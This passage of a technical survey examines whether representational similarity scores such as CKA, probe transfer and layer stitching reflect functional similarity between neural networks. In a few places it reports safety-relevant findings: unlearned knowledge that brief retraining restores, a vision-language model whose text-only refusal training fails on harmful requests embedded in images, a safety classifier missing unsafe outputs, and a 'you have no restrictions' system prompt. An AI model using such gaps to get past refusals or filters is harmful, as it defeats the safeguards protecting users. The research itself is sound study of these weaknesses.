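Bias is less of a concern here than in the reasoning study. Every pair of models received the same texts for a given dataset, and the trends were similar with debiased CKA and with another way of combining the layers. Differences in general ability, measured by a standard knowledge test, didn't explain the trends either. After Potter and colleagues accounted for how differently the two models played, CKA still predicted the results in the public goods game and divide-a-dollar, but not in the beauty contest.

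The effects look smaller in a combined analysis that also accounted for whether the two models were identical, came from the same family, used the same tokenizer or differed in size. In that analysis, moving from the least to the most similar pair raised cooperation by 0.060 standard deviations. CKA was still the strongest of the five predictors, but so small an effect would be hard to notice in a single pair. The figure may understate the effect within each game if the team standardized results across games with very different scales.

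The early layers predicted cooperation and variety best. Potter and colleagues suggest that models cooperate more easily when they understand words in similar ways. That is plausible, but *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) points out that CKA on ordinary texts can't show whether models agree about meaning or only respond to the same words. The results are also correlational. Models trained on similar data could have similar representations and cooperate well without one causing the other.

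The multi-agent study and the reasoning study are compatible because they make different comparisons. Potter and colleagues compared many pairs of models on the same texts and found that CKA partly predicts which pairs will work well together. Usama and Chang compared CKA scores for the same pairs on different problems, where the problems themselves can change the score. Neither result implies that two models with a high CKA will give the same answer to a particular question.

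### Why small changes barely move the score

Comparing a model with an altered version of itself avoids differences in vocabulary and architecture, but it also exposes another weakness of CKA. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026), a paper on system prompts (the instructions a model receives before a user's message), proves that a small change to a representation has only a second-order effect on CKA.

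Since CKA is a cosine, a small angle $\theta$ between the two matrices of inner products gives

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \cos\theta \approx 1 - \frac{\theta^2}{2}$$

CKA is the cosine of an angle that grows at most in proportion to the size of a small change $E$ to the activations, so CKA falls at most in proportion to the square of that size. The output of a linear readout with weights $w$ changes by $Ew$, which is proportional to $E$. Making the change ten times smaller therefore makes its effect on the readout ten times smaller but its effect on CKA about a hundred times smaller. For example, CKA is 0.995 at an angle of 0.1 radians and 0.99995 at 0.01 radians. A model can change its answer with almost no drop in CKA if the readout is sensitive to the direction of the change.

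Usama and Chang tested 20 system prompts in 17 models, using 100 general questions and requests. They measured the share of layers where CKA with the unprompted model fell below 0.95. That share averaged 50.3% for prompts that assigned a persona, such as a Shakespearean actor, but only 7.3% for prompts about safety. Yet a probe could identify the type of prompt at every layer, including those where CKA stayed high, with an average accuracy of 97.8% across the 14 smaller models.

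CKA scores near 1 may have been correct for ordinary questions, because a safety prompt should barely change the model's behavior on them. The team computed CKA over the tokens of each question, which may also have inflated the scores for short questions.

Usama and Chang also argue that restrictive safety prompts and the instruction "you have no restrictions" use the same internal pathways. Their evidence is that the CKA scores for the two kinds of prompt rise and fall together across layers (average correlation 0.997). But each score compares a prompted model with the unprompted one, so it reflects how much the prompt changes the activations, not the direction of the change. Two prompts could move the activations equally far in opposite directions and get nearly the same scores.

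Among the 17 models, those with low CKA scores in more of their layers also gave more varied answers under different prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.761.

### Models that seem to have forgotten

Unlearning is further training that tries to remove particular knowledge or behavior from a model. It provides clearer cases of a high CKA alongside a large change in behavior. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, applied 100 rounds of unlearning to Yi-6B, a language model with six billion parameters. They then briefly trained it again on the material it was supposed to forget, which consisted of scientific abstracts and computer code. The strength of unlearning depended on the learning rate, the size of each training step:

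| Learning rate | Original accuracy | After unlearning | After relearning | CKA with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | 78.9% | 16.8% | 80.8% | about 1 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 78.9% | 9.1% | 80.0% | about 1 |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | 78.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% | low, even after relearning |

At the two lower rates, CKA stayed high while accuracy collapsed. CKA missed a change in function if function means the model's answers, but the high score was probably right if function means the information available to a readout, because brief training restored the accuracy. Xu and colleagues explain that small weight changes, especially in the last layers, can greatly alter a model's outputs while leaving its earlier representations almost intact.

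A further test makes it less likely that training on the forgotten material restored accuracy only by teaching it again. At a learning rate of $6\times10^{-6}$, unlearning reduced accuracy to zero, and the same amount of training on unrelated text brought it back to 65.7%. Attack prompts and worked examples restored almost no accuracy, so the information was not readily available without changing the weights.

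Much of what the model recovered was probably general ability rather than specific memories. At the two lower rates in the table, accuracy on material the model was supposed to retain had also fallen, from 65.5% to 14.4% and 6.2%. High CKA in this experiment therefore shows that the model could recover, but not that it still remembered any particular abstract or piece of code.

Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, found a similar case in LLaVA-1.5, a model that accepts both text and images. They trained it to refuse harmful written requests and tested it on harmful images. The attack success rate on these images fell from 86% to 1%, but CKA between the original and retrained models was still 0.95. The team used debiased CKA on 100 images, so the standard estimator's inflation doesn't explain the high score. This result was the exception among six combinations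 of model and training data. In the other five, a lower CKA went with a larger reduction in harmful responses to the type of input that the training hadn't covered.

In LLaVA, the score stayed high despite a large change in behavior, although some evidence suggests it correctly reflected harmful knowledge that remained in the model. When Balaji and colleagues wrote harmful requests inside images, the retrained model failed to refuse 69.2% of them. An automatic safety classifier flagged only 16.3% of the responses as unsafe. Human reviewers found that this classifier missed most of the unsafe responses from retrained models, but the 69.2% figure includes some meaningless text, so the true rate of unsafe responses is probably between the two.

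## Probe transfer as a functional test, and what a high score guarantees about it

CKA stayed near 1 in the unlearned language models while their accuracy collapsed, and Xu and colleagues had to retrain the models to find out that their accuracy could recover. A probe tests more directly what a representation contains. If a probe trained on one network also works on another network's activations, both networks hold the information it reads, in forms that a simple map can translate.

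### Moving a probe between networks

Two networks order their units differently and often have different numbers of them, so a probe can't read a second network's activations directly. Call the network that supplies the probe the donor and the other one the recipient. Probe transfer then has four steps:

1. Train a probe on the donor's representation of some labeled inputs.
2. Run both networks on a separate set of inputs, and fit a map that predicts the donor's activations from the recipient's. This step uses no labels.
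3. Pass the recipient's activations for new test inputs through the map and then through the unchanged probe.
4. Compare the accuracy with that of a probe trained directly on the recipient, with always guessing the most common class, and with a probe that went through the same steps after training on shuffled labels.

Step 2 has to exclude labels because a linear map followed by a linear probe is a linear probe on the recipient. If labels guided the map, the experimenter would be training a new probe in two pieces. For the same reason, the score of a probe trained directly on the recipient is an upper limit on the transferred probe's score, apart from sampling noise. Fitting the map also requires many more inputs than the recipient has units. With fewer inputs than units, linear regression can fit the donor's activations perfectly even from random numbers.

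Layers B and C from the opening example have a CKA of 0.97. A probe on B can tell the third input from the fourth by reading B's second unit. C gives both inputs the same activations, so no map from C can recover this unit, and the transferred probe fails. In the other direction, every linear probe trained on C works on B. The result depends on which network the probe was trained on, whereas CKA is the same in both directions.

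Successful probe transfer doesn't mean that two networks give the same answers. Moving every class logit in a copy of a classifier to a different position makes the copy disagree with the original on every input, but the map between them restores the order of the logits, so the probe still transfers perfectly.

### A three-point gain in language models

In one example of probe transfer, Usama and Chang trained a probe to predict a language model's correctness, then used it on other models, where it was right 66% of the time.

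Transferred probes scored 66%, compared with 62.9% for always guessing each model's more common outcome. They therefore avoided only about one in twelve of the mistakes that constant guessing makes. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 55%, so comparing against them alone makes transfer look more successful than it was. The gain over constant guessing was fairly consistent, appearing in 78 of 91 pairs, so some information probably does transfer.

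It isn't clear what that information is. The problems came from four test sets, and if models do better on some sets than others, a probe could predict correctness better than chance just by identifying the set. Running the test within each set would rule this out. The 66% is also hard to interpret without the score of the recipient's own probe. If that probe reached 67%, nearly everything it could detect would have transferred, but if it reached 85%, most of it would not. The paper's main text also doesn't explain how a probe is transferred between models whose layers differ in width.

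### Training a new probe on each network

Many experiments omit the map and train a separate probe on each network. Equal accuracy then shows only that both representations contain the probed information. The two probes may still rely on different features and make different mistakes.

Feng, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Transferred Discrepancy*, proposed comparing the probes' predictions instead of their accuracies. For $n$ inputs and a chosen task, their measure is

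$$\mathrm{TD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d\big(h_1(x_i),\, h_2(x_i)\big)$$

Here $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the predictions of the two new probes, and $d$ is any measure of how far apart two predictions are. For classification, $d$ is 1 when the predicted classes differ and 0 otherwise, so the transferred discrepancy is 1 minus the probes' agreement rate. For several tasks, Feng and colleagues take the largest discrepancy across them.

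They trained 32-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 images, using either the original ten classes or those classes merged into five or two groups. They then removed each network's classifier and trained new ones. The table gives the share of test images on which the new classifiers disagreed, averaged over ten repetitions.

| Networks compared | CKA | Ten classes | Five groups | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
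| Both trained on two groups, different seeds | 0.96 | 37.5% | 26.3% | 1.6% |
| Both trained on five groups, different seeds | 0.92 | 21.4% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| One trained on ten classes, one on five groups | 0.70 | 21.6% | – | – |

The pair of networks with the highest CKA disagreed most on the ten-class task, though they disagreed on fewer than 2% of images in the two-group task they had learned. Feng and colleagues computed CKA on the full test set, so a shortage of inputs can't explain the high score. More likely, training on two groups gives both networks the same dominant component, which separates the groups. Information about the finer classes would then be in small components, where differences barely affect CKA.

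Part of the 37.5% disagreement may reflect uncertain predictions rather than different features. Training on two groups put little pressure on the networks to keep the ten classes apart, and when a probe scores two classes almost equally, a tiny difference in the representation can change its prediction. Training two probes on the same network, each with a different half of the data, would show how much disagreement arises even when the network is the same.

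*How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* also compares separately trained probes, but on blended images. Three random training images define a plane in pixel space, and both probes classify the images at 2,500 grid points on that plane. The score is the share of points on which they agree, across 500 such planes. This shows where each probe places its boundaries between classes, including in regions with no test images. The paper used the score only to compare a layer with itself at different stages of training, but it would also work for two networks. Most of the blended images don't look like real photographs, so disagreement on them may not matter in use.

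### From one task to all linear tasks

The result of any such comparison depends on the chosen task. In *GULP*, Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) tried to cover every linear task at once. Given a numerical target for each input, one can fit a ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, from each representation to the targets and measure the gap between the two sets of predictions. The GULP distance is meant to be the largest such gap over all targets of limited size.

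The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, decides how much small components count. If a component has variance $v$, the regression recovers a fraction $v/(v+\lambda)$ of a target that lies along it. Take the earlier representation with one component of variance 100 and a hundred of variance 1, rescaled so that the variances sum to 1. These are the fractions recovered:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Target along the large component | Target along a small component |
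|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 33% |
| 1 | 33% | 0.5% |

GULP behaves like CCA when the penalty $\lambda$ is close to zero and more like CKA when it is large. A researcher has to decide how faint a signal a readout should be able to use, and does so explicitly by choosing $\lambda$.

GULP has a closed formula, so it can be computed without searching through the tasks. However, the published derivation picks the worst target separately for each input, and there may be no single target that is worst for all of them. The formula therefore gives an upper bound on the largest gap and usually exceeds it.

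Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested GULP on 37 pretrained ImageNet networks. They gave 5,000 images random numerical labels, fitted a ridge regression on each network's representations, and measured how much the predictions differed between networks on 3,000 other images. At every penalty they tried, GULP with the same penalty ranked pairs of networks by this difference better than CKA or CCA did. This is a fair check of the theory, but it used the kind of readout that GULP assumes. In preliminary experiments with logistic regression, the usual choice for a classification probe, GULP no longer predicted the differences.

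### CKA as an average over readouts

CKA has a similar interpretation, which Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, worked out. Let $z$ hold one numerical target per input. Choose readout weights $w$ to maximize

$$\frac{1}{n}\,z^\top Xw - \frac{b}{2}\|w\|^2$$

The first term rewards outputs that line up with the targets, and the second penalizes large weights. The best weights are $X^\top z/(nb)$, so the outputs are $XX^\top z = Kz$ up to a constant factor. Up to that factor, the output for each input is the sum of all inputs' targets, each weighted by the inner product between that input's activations and those of the input being evaluated.

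The second representation gives $Lz$ in the same way. If the targets are random, with equal variance and no correlation between inputs, the average inner product of the two outputs is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Kz)^\top (Lz)\big] = \langle K, L\rangle$$

Dividing by the norms of $K$ and $L$ gives linear CKA. So CKA measures how well the two networks' readouts align, averaged over random targets.

If we scale both matrices to norm 1, each readout's average squared output is 1 and the average squared gap between them is $2(1-\mathrm{CKA})$. At a CKA of 0.95, the average squared gap is 0.10, so the typical gap is about 32% of the typical output. At 0.99, the average squared gap is 0.02 and the typical gap is about 14%. For unrelated representations, the average squared gap approaches 2. High CKA therefore gives a fairly strong guarantee about the average gap.

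This guarantee is compatible with the failures because small components contribute little to the average. In the example with variances of 100 and 1, deleting the hundred small components leaves CKA at 0.995. For a target that lies along one deleted component, the readout of the intact representation gives an output of size 0.01, and the readout of the reduced one gives zero. The reduced network has lost that target completely, but the loss adds almost nothing to the average gap. An ordinary probe on the intact network could use a large weight to amplify the faint signal, but the readout behind CKA cannot.

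Harvey and colleagues also give a formula for the score on the worst target. With centered activations, this score cannot exceed zero because neither readout responds to a constant target, so it would be informative only for a restricted set of targets. They also show that a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average gap between readouts. However, when the representations differ in many dimensions, the gap can still be small even if the distance is large.

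### What scores of 0.95 and 0.99 guarantee

*Contravariance Theory* proves that a CKA near 1 forces the activations themselves to be close. Suppose the first network has no more units than the second. After the best rotation and one change of scale, the share of the second network's variance that the first fails to reproduce is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2r\,(1-\mathrm{CKA})}{\mathrm{PR}}}$$

This is the paper's bound divided by the second network's total variance. PR is the second network's participation ratio, and $r$ is the rank of the difference between the two inner-product matrices after rescaling. The rank can't exceed the total number of units in the two networks.

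| Case | CKA 0.95 | CKA 0.99 | CKA needed for at most 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine equal components in each network ($r$ = 18, PR = 9) | 45% | 20% | 0.9975 |
| 512 units in each network ($r$ = 1,024, PR = 20) | no guarantee | no guarantee | 0.9999 |

The first row is roughly what we would expect just before the output of a ten-class classifier if the classes form tight, evenly spaced clusters. The second row is closer to a typical hidden layer, and in that case the map can miss everything even when CKA is 0.99.

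When we delete the hundred small components, the reduced representation leaves 50% of the original variance unexplained. The bound's maximum is 50.3%, so a better proof couldn't tighten it much in this case. The paper also gives a stronger bound, in which the unexplained share falls in proportion to $1-\mathrm{CKA}$, but it requires the smallest nonzero components to stay above some fixed size, which excludes the small components whose deletion causes the loss here.

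For probes, the share of variance matters less than whether the particular direction a probe reads has survived. Suppose one network spreads its variance equally over $d$ directions. Let $q$ be the fraction of the variance along the worst-preserved direction that a linear regression can recover from the other network. CKA is highest when the second network reproduces the other $d-1$ directions perfectly, in which case it equals $\sqrt{(d-1+q^2)/d}$. An observed score therefore guarantees that

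$$q \ge \sqrt{1 - d\,(1-\mathrm{CKA}^2)}$$

whenever the expression under the root is positive, and guarantees nothing otherwise.

| Number of equal directions | Lowest possible $q$ at CKA 0.95 | Lowest possible $q$ at CKA 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

With nine directions, a score of 0.99 is good evidence that any linear readout of the class structure has a close counterpart in the other network, but a score of 0.95 guarantees little. When the variances differ, a direction can disappear entirely if its share of the summed squared variances is below $1-\mathrm{CKA}^2$, which is 9.75% at a score of 0.95 and 1.99% at 0.99. This is consistent with the ResNets trained on two groups, where a CKA of 0.96 could guarantee that the division between the groups is preserved, but not the ten classes inside them.

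As *Contravariance Theory* also notes, these guarantees generally cover only the inputs used to compute the score.

A low CKA, on the other hand, doesn't rule out perfect probe transfer. *Contravariance Theory* constructs two networks that use the same two uncorrelated features. One has $M$ copies of the first feature and one copy of the second, and the other has the reverse. Their CKA is $2M/(M^2+1)$, or 0.20 for ten copies, yet a linear map turns either representation exactly into the other, so any linear probe would transfer without loss.

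The paper's theory suggests that linear regression between representations should track behavior better than CKA does among networks that have all learned a hard task well. Bo and colleagues found the opposite, but many of their comparisons involved untrained networks, which the theory doesn't cover. The prediction still needs a test on well-trained networks alone.

### Why a lossless map is a stronger condition than a high CKA

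Almudévar and Ortega prove that lossless maps in both directions guarantee functional similarity. Suppose a map $\psi$ turns the first network's representation $Z_1$ into the second's, so that $Z_2 = \psi(Z_1)$. Then any readout $h$ of $Z_2$ has an equivalent readout of $Z_1$, namely $h(\psi(Z_1))$. If a map also exists in the other direction, each network can support every readout that the other can. This argument requires the combined readout to be of a permitted kind, which holds for linear maps and linear readouts because a chain of linear steps is linear.

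The argument doesn't involve CKA. It requires maps that lose nothing and lets the readouts be refitted, so it doesn't apply to the networks' original classifiers. Their practical score is the share of variance that the maps recover in the worse of the two directions. A score just below 1 doesn't guarantee anything about an arbitrary task, because the label may depend on the small share that the maps miss. The close link they observed was for ordinary image classification tasks, not tasks chosen to depend on low-variance components.

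They also prove that similarity on a detailed task carries over to any coarser version of it. If two representations are equally informative about dog breeds, they are equally informative about whether an image shows a dog, since the breed determines the answer. They tested this by comparing networks trained on CIFAR-100's 100 classes, first on those classes and then on the 20 broader categories that contain them. Functional similarity was higher on the broad categories, with rare exceptions among very similar pairs, which they attribute to noise in training the maps.

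Networks that agree on coarse labels may still disagree on detailed ones. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, the two-group networks agreed on more than 98% of images when the task was to name the group, but on fewer than 63% when it was to name the class. Probe transfer should therefore use the most detailed labels available.

### What a successful probe leaves open

A network may not use information that a probe can read. When Usama and Chang removed the directions that their correctness probe used, few of the models' answers changed. Another intervention had a larger effect. In six of the models, they switched off individual attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. Switching off the most influential head they tried changed between 20% and 63% of the answers, depending on the model. The comparison is rough, because switching off a head disrupts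 far more than information about correctness, but it suggests that the readable signal had little to do with how the models reached their answers.

A network can also use information that a linear probe misses, because its later layers are nonlinear. A transfer may therefore fail only because the map or the probe was too simple. A more flexible probe could find the information, but it might also compute the answer from features that the network never combines.

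A linear probe also tests only part of the representation. A probe for ten classes bases its predictions on at most nine directions, so in a layer of 512 units, two networks could differ along the other 503 without affecting the result. Adding tasks covers more directions, but only those relevant to what people have labeled. Random targets like those in the GULP experiment cover the directions more evenly, but very few correspond to tasks a user would give the network.

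## Layer stitching as a functional test, and how it misleads

A probe reads only the few directions its task needs and bypasses the network's own later layers. Layer stitching instead uses a network's later layers as the readout. The experimenter feeds the early-layer output of one network, the front model, into the later layers of another, the end model, and checks whether the combination still does the task.

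### Joining two networks

Write $f_{\le l}$ for the front model up to layer $l$ and $g_{>m}$ for the end model after layer $m$. A small map $T$ connects them:

$$h(x) = g_{>m}\big(T(f_{\le l}(x))\big)$$

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose one layer in each network, usually at the same position, and freeze all the weights.
2. Insert an affine map, which multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant. Convolutional networks use a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same affine map at every position in the image.
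3. Train the map and nothing else.
4. On test inputs, measure the stitched network's accuracy, or how often it agrees with the end model.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, credit model stitching to a 2015 paper by Lenc and Vedaldi. They report a stitching penalty, the stitched network's error minus the end model's error. If the end model misclassifies 6% of images and the stitched network 8%, the penalty is 2 percentage points.

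The stitching map has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself. As a check, Bansal and colleagues used an untrained network as the front model and found high penalties, especially at late layers. A test that fine-tuned all the later layers instead of training a small map could fail to distinguish a trained front model from an untrained one.

Stitching leaves out the front model's later layers, so it can't show whether the two original networks agree. For example, a classifier and a copy with every class logit moved to a different position never predict the same class, but their hidden layers are identical, so a stitch between those layers works perfectly.

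### What stitching adds to CKA

Stitching tests whether the end model can use a representation, while CKA compares only geometry. Adding 1,000 units of random noise to a layer lowers its CKA with the original, but a stitching map can give those units zero weight. Shuffling the positions in a convolutional layer's activations leaves CKA at 1, but a 1×1 convolution can't undo the shuffle, so stitching can detect the loss of spatial structure. Stitching can also succeed in one direction and fail in the other. Bansal and colleagues add that a stitching penalty of 3 points has a clear meaning, while the difference between a CKA of 0.9 and one of 0.8 is hard to interpret.

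One experiment compared a ResNet-18 trained on labeled CIFAR-10 images with one trained by SimCLR, which learns features without labels. CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3%. If function means usefulness to the end model, the low CKA scores wrongly indicated a functional difference.

Stitching in early layers trained on 25,000 images raised the accuracy of a network trained on 10,000. In another test, the front model had learned only to tell animals from objects, yet the first half of its layers worked about as well in a ten-class network as that network's own. This is compatible with the large disagreements that Feng and colleagues found between two-group networks, because they probed the layer just before the classifier.

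In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) stitched together networks that differed only in their starting weights. In ResNet-20, the stitched networks nearly matched the end model's accuracy at most layers. The worst result came from stitching after the first convolutional layer, where the stitched network kept 80% of that accuracy.

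They also stitched a trained network to itself, starting with an identity map, and then trained the map to lower CKA while keeping task performance. CKA fell below 0.7, while accuracy stayed essentially the same. Across ordinary pairs of ResNets, CKA between the mapped activations and the end model's own activations averaged 0.922. Function was therefore essentially unchanged as measured by accuracy, though individual predictions may have changed.

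Another experiment limited the map to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. Training the map on the task gave higher accuracy than choosing the dimensions that best reproduced the end model's activations, so the directions that explain the most variance weren't the most useful to the later layers. CKA can miss small but important components for the same reason.

### How the training objective changes the verdict

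Experimenters train the map in three main ways, and each counts different things as a mismatch:

| Training target | What it accepts | What it counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | Any activations that lead to the right class | Wrong classes, including those the end model also gets wrong |
| The end model's outputs | Any activations that lead to the same outputs | Any departure from those outputs, even a correction |
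| The end model's activations (direct matching) | Only activations close to the end model's own | Every mismatch, even in directions that the later layers ignore |

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, argue that the first two objectives may be too forgiving and direct matching may be too strict. They propose an intermediate objective that matches the end model's activations at the stitched layer and at later layers up to the one before the classifier. Csiszárik and colleagues found that using true labels or the end model's outputs as targets gave highly correlated results, but Athanasiadis and colleagues found settings where the two behave differently.

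A stitch may fail only because the map joining the two models was trained poorly. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) joined two large vision models, DINOv2, trained on images alone, and SigLIP2, trained on images and text, and tested the combination on fMoW, a set of satellite images. With DINOv2 as the front model and the stitch after layer 2 of 24, training the map directly on the labels gave 25.1% accuracy. Direct matching gave 49.4%, and matching SigLIP2's final features gave 51.4%. Matching the final features first and then training on the labels gave 51.7%.

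All these versions used the same frozen layers and the same kind of map, so the 25.1% can't have come from missing information in the front model. Mai and colleagues attribute that result to the difficulty of training a map through many frozen layers. Csiszárik and colleagues likewise describe stitched performance as only a lower bound, since training can get stuck, and they got the most consistent results by starting the map from the least-squares solution. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues list the training of the map as a source of instability.

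When Mai and colleagues used direct matching for shallow stitches, it left only a tiny error at the stitched layer, but the final features still differed substantially from the end model's, apparently because the later layers magnified the mismatch.

### When similar activations guarantee a good stitch

Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, prove a bound that includes this magnification. Let $R$ be the end model's expected squared error on the task. Let $\tilde A$ be the squared error that remains after the best linear regression from the front model's activations to the end model's. Finally, let $\kappa$ limit how much the later layers can magnify a difference in their input. The best linear stitch then has an error of at most

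$$R + \kappa^2\tilde A + 2\kappa\sqrt{\tilde A R} = \left(\sqrt{R} + \kappa\sqrt{\tilde A}\right)^2$$

With $R = 0.04$, $\tilde A = 0.01$ and $\kappa = 2$, the bound is 0.16. With $\kappa = 10$, it is 1.44, which may be too high to guarantee anything useful. The theorem requires a linear map, squared error and later layers with a finite $\kappa$. It applies to averages over all possible inputs, not over a finite sample.

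Insulla and colleagues describe this as a link between kernel alignment and stitching, but $\tilde A$ is not the CKA score. In the earlier example, deleting the hundred small components left CKA at 0.995, but $\tilde A$ is half of the total variance for a stitch from the reduced representation into the intact one. A high CKA therefore doesn't guarantee a small bound. They also note that a successful stitch doesn't imply similar representations.

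A separate result shows that, under squared error and with both networks trained for the same task, stitching into a final linear layer gives a best error equal to the front model's own best error. The map and the linear layer together form a new linear readout, so the test at that position gives almost no information about the end model.

### Activations foreign to the end model

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that small ResNets could reach high accuracy when the stitch led from a late layer of the front model into a much earlier layer of the end model, even though those layers should have different functions. Hernandez and colleagues suspected that the stitch was producing activations that differed from the end model's usual ones but happened to give similar results.

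Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested this suspicion on ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. They started with a basic check. For a given layer, the most similar layer in the same network should be the layer itself, and the most similar layer in another network should be the one at the same position. These are the success rates:

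| Measure | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Other network, ResNet | Other network, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching, map trained on labels | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Stitching, direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Error left by direct matching | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |

Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time for the ResNets and 8.3% for the transformers. Near-ties may explain some of the failures within a single network. Many stitched networks came close to the end model's full accuracy, so tiny differences in training could decide which layer ranked first.

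Balogh and Jelasity also have evidence that doesn't depend on rankings. For each layer of the end model, they trained a detector to distinguish the layer's usual activations from unfamiliar ones. They then measured how well it separated usual activations from stitched ones, where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means complete separation. For maps trained on labels, the value was often close to 1 even when accuracy was excellent. Some layers stitched to themselves also ended up with unfamiliar activations, even though the map initially changed nothing. With direct matching, accurate stitched networks also had activations that the detector accepted as normal.

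They prefer direct matching mainly for this reason. It also did well on the tests by Ding and colleagues. When the team deleted components, stitched accuracy under direct matching had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.92 with probe accuracy across six combinations of network and dataset, compared with 0.63 to 0.90 for CKA. When layers and seeds varied, the correlations were 0.89 to 0.98 for direct matching and 0.86 to 0.99 for CKA. Part of direct matching's advantage on deletions may arise because stitched accuracy and probe accuracy both measure success on the same task. One of the correlations for layers and seeds wasn't statistically significant for Procrustes distance, which Ding and colleagues had recommended.

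Unfamiliar activations are a problem for the claim that the end model processes the other network's activations as it processes its own, but not for the claim that the front model's layer contains enough information for the task. Balogh and Jelasity still consider maps trained on labels suitable for showing a lack of similarity, though the 25.1% result from Mai and colleagues shows that such a map can fail for reasons other than dissimilarity.

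### Stitching noise into a trained network

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, asked whether stitching can distinguish networks that rely on different information. They put handwritten digits on colored backgrounds, with one color per digit, so a network could classify an image by either shape or color. In one test, the front model had learned to use only color and the end model only shape. The stitched network was more accurate than the end model at every layer they tried.

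The color-trained network might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, the team trained a front model on plain patches of color and used only such patches to train and test the map. The end model was trained on ordinary grayscale digits, which it classified with 99.0% accuracy. The stitched network classified the color patches, which contained no digits, with 100% accuracy at every layer.

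They then replaced the front model with random noise. They chose a random center for each class, scattered points around it, and treated the points as activations. This also worked with an ImageNet network as the end model, except at the earliest layers. The table includes three other combinations of 50-layer ResNets:

| Stitch | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Final linear layer | Baseline |
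|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise into ImageNet | 4.8% | 4.1% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |
| Ten-class ImageNet into birdsong | 15.4% | 19.0% | 25.0% | 46.2% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet into Stylized ImageNet | 58.4% | 58.6% | 61.5% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized ImageNet into ImageNet | 10.6% | 11.2% | 17.6% | 30.3% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

The baseline is the end model's accuracy on its own task, except in the third row, where it is the end model's accuracy on ImageNet photographs. The birdsong network classifies images of sound recordings by species. Stylized ImageNet changes the textures in photographs so that a network has to rely on shape.

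Smith and colleagues think these stitches worked mainly because the front representations were already well clustered by class. A simple case shows why this is enough. Suppose a layer has at least nine units and the front model's ten classes form tight clusters with centers $c_1, \dots, c_{10}$. For each class $k$, pick an activation $t_k$ that the end model assigns confidently to that class. Unless the centers happen to line up in some special way, there is an affine map with

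$$Wc_k + b = t_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

Points near $c_k$ then land near $t_k$, and the end model gives the right class. The argument doesn't depend on what the clusters represent. A stitched network can also beat the end model this way, because the stitched network's accuracy depends on how well the front model separates the classes. A 1×1 convolution has less freedom than this map, because it applies the same matrix at every position, but it doesn't have to reach any particular $t_k$. As expected, accuracy fell when the team spread the noise more widely around each center.

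The same freedom let them stitch a digit network to itself with every label moved up by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. This worked best in the later layers. The untrained-network control used by Bansal and colleagues can't detect this problem, because a network with random weights doesn't usually sort images into classes.

The birdsong result is much weaker evidence than the noise and color results, where stitching succeeded at hidden layers. In the birdsong experiment, the stitched network beat its baseline only at the final linear layer, where stitching amounts to training a new linear classifier on the front model's features. The same applies to the 74.3% in the third row, which is close to the ImageNet network's own 76.1%.

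Smith and colleagues deliberately departed from the usual procedure in these tests by training the map on a different task from the end model's. But they used the usual procedure in the experiment where every image had both a digit and a matching color, and it still couldn't distinguish the shape network from the color network. This matters because networks often learn to rely on shortcuts and may fail when those shortcuts disappear.

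Their results also weaken the idea that a stitch which improves accuracy reveals a better representation. Color networks improved the shape network, but the shape network also improved color networks at some layers, and they can't both have the better representation. Even stitching the shape network to itself raised its accuracy. Mai and colleagues ran a useful control, inserting the same map into each network on its own. Their stitched vision models beat both controls, so the map's extra capacity didn't explain the whole gain.

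Whether the noise result is an error depends on the definition of function. Almudévar and Ortega define it by the information a representation holds about the label, which well-separated noise clusters do hold. They prove that a perfect stitch is possible exactly when the front representation contains all the label information in the end model's representation, provided the end model uses its own representation optimally and the stitching map is unrestricted. So stitching correctly detects label information, but it doesn't show that the two networks extracted that information from the same features of the input.

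### Training the map on identically represented inputs

Athanasiadis and colleagues try to make stitching sensitive to those features. They use Nanda and colleagues' search to replace each training image with an artificial one that the front model represents almost identically. They then train the map on the artificial images and test it on real ones.

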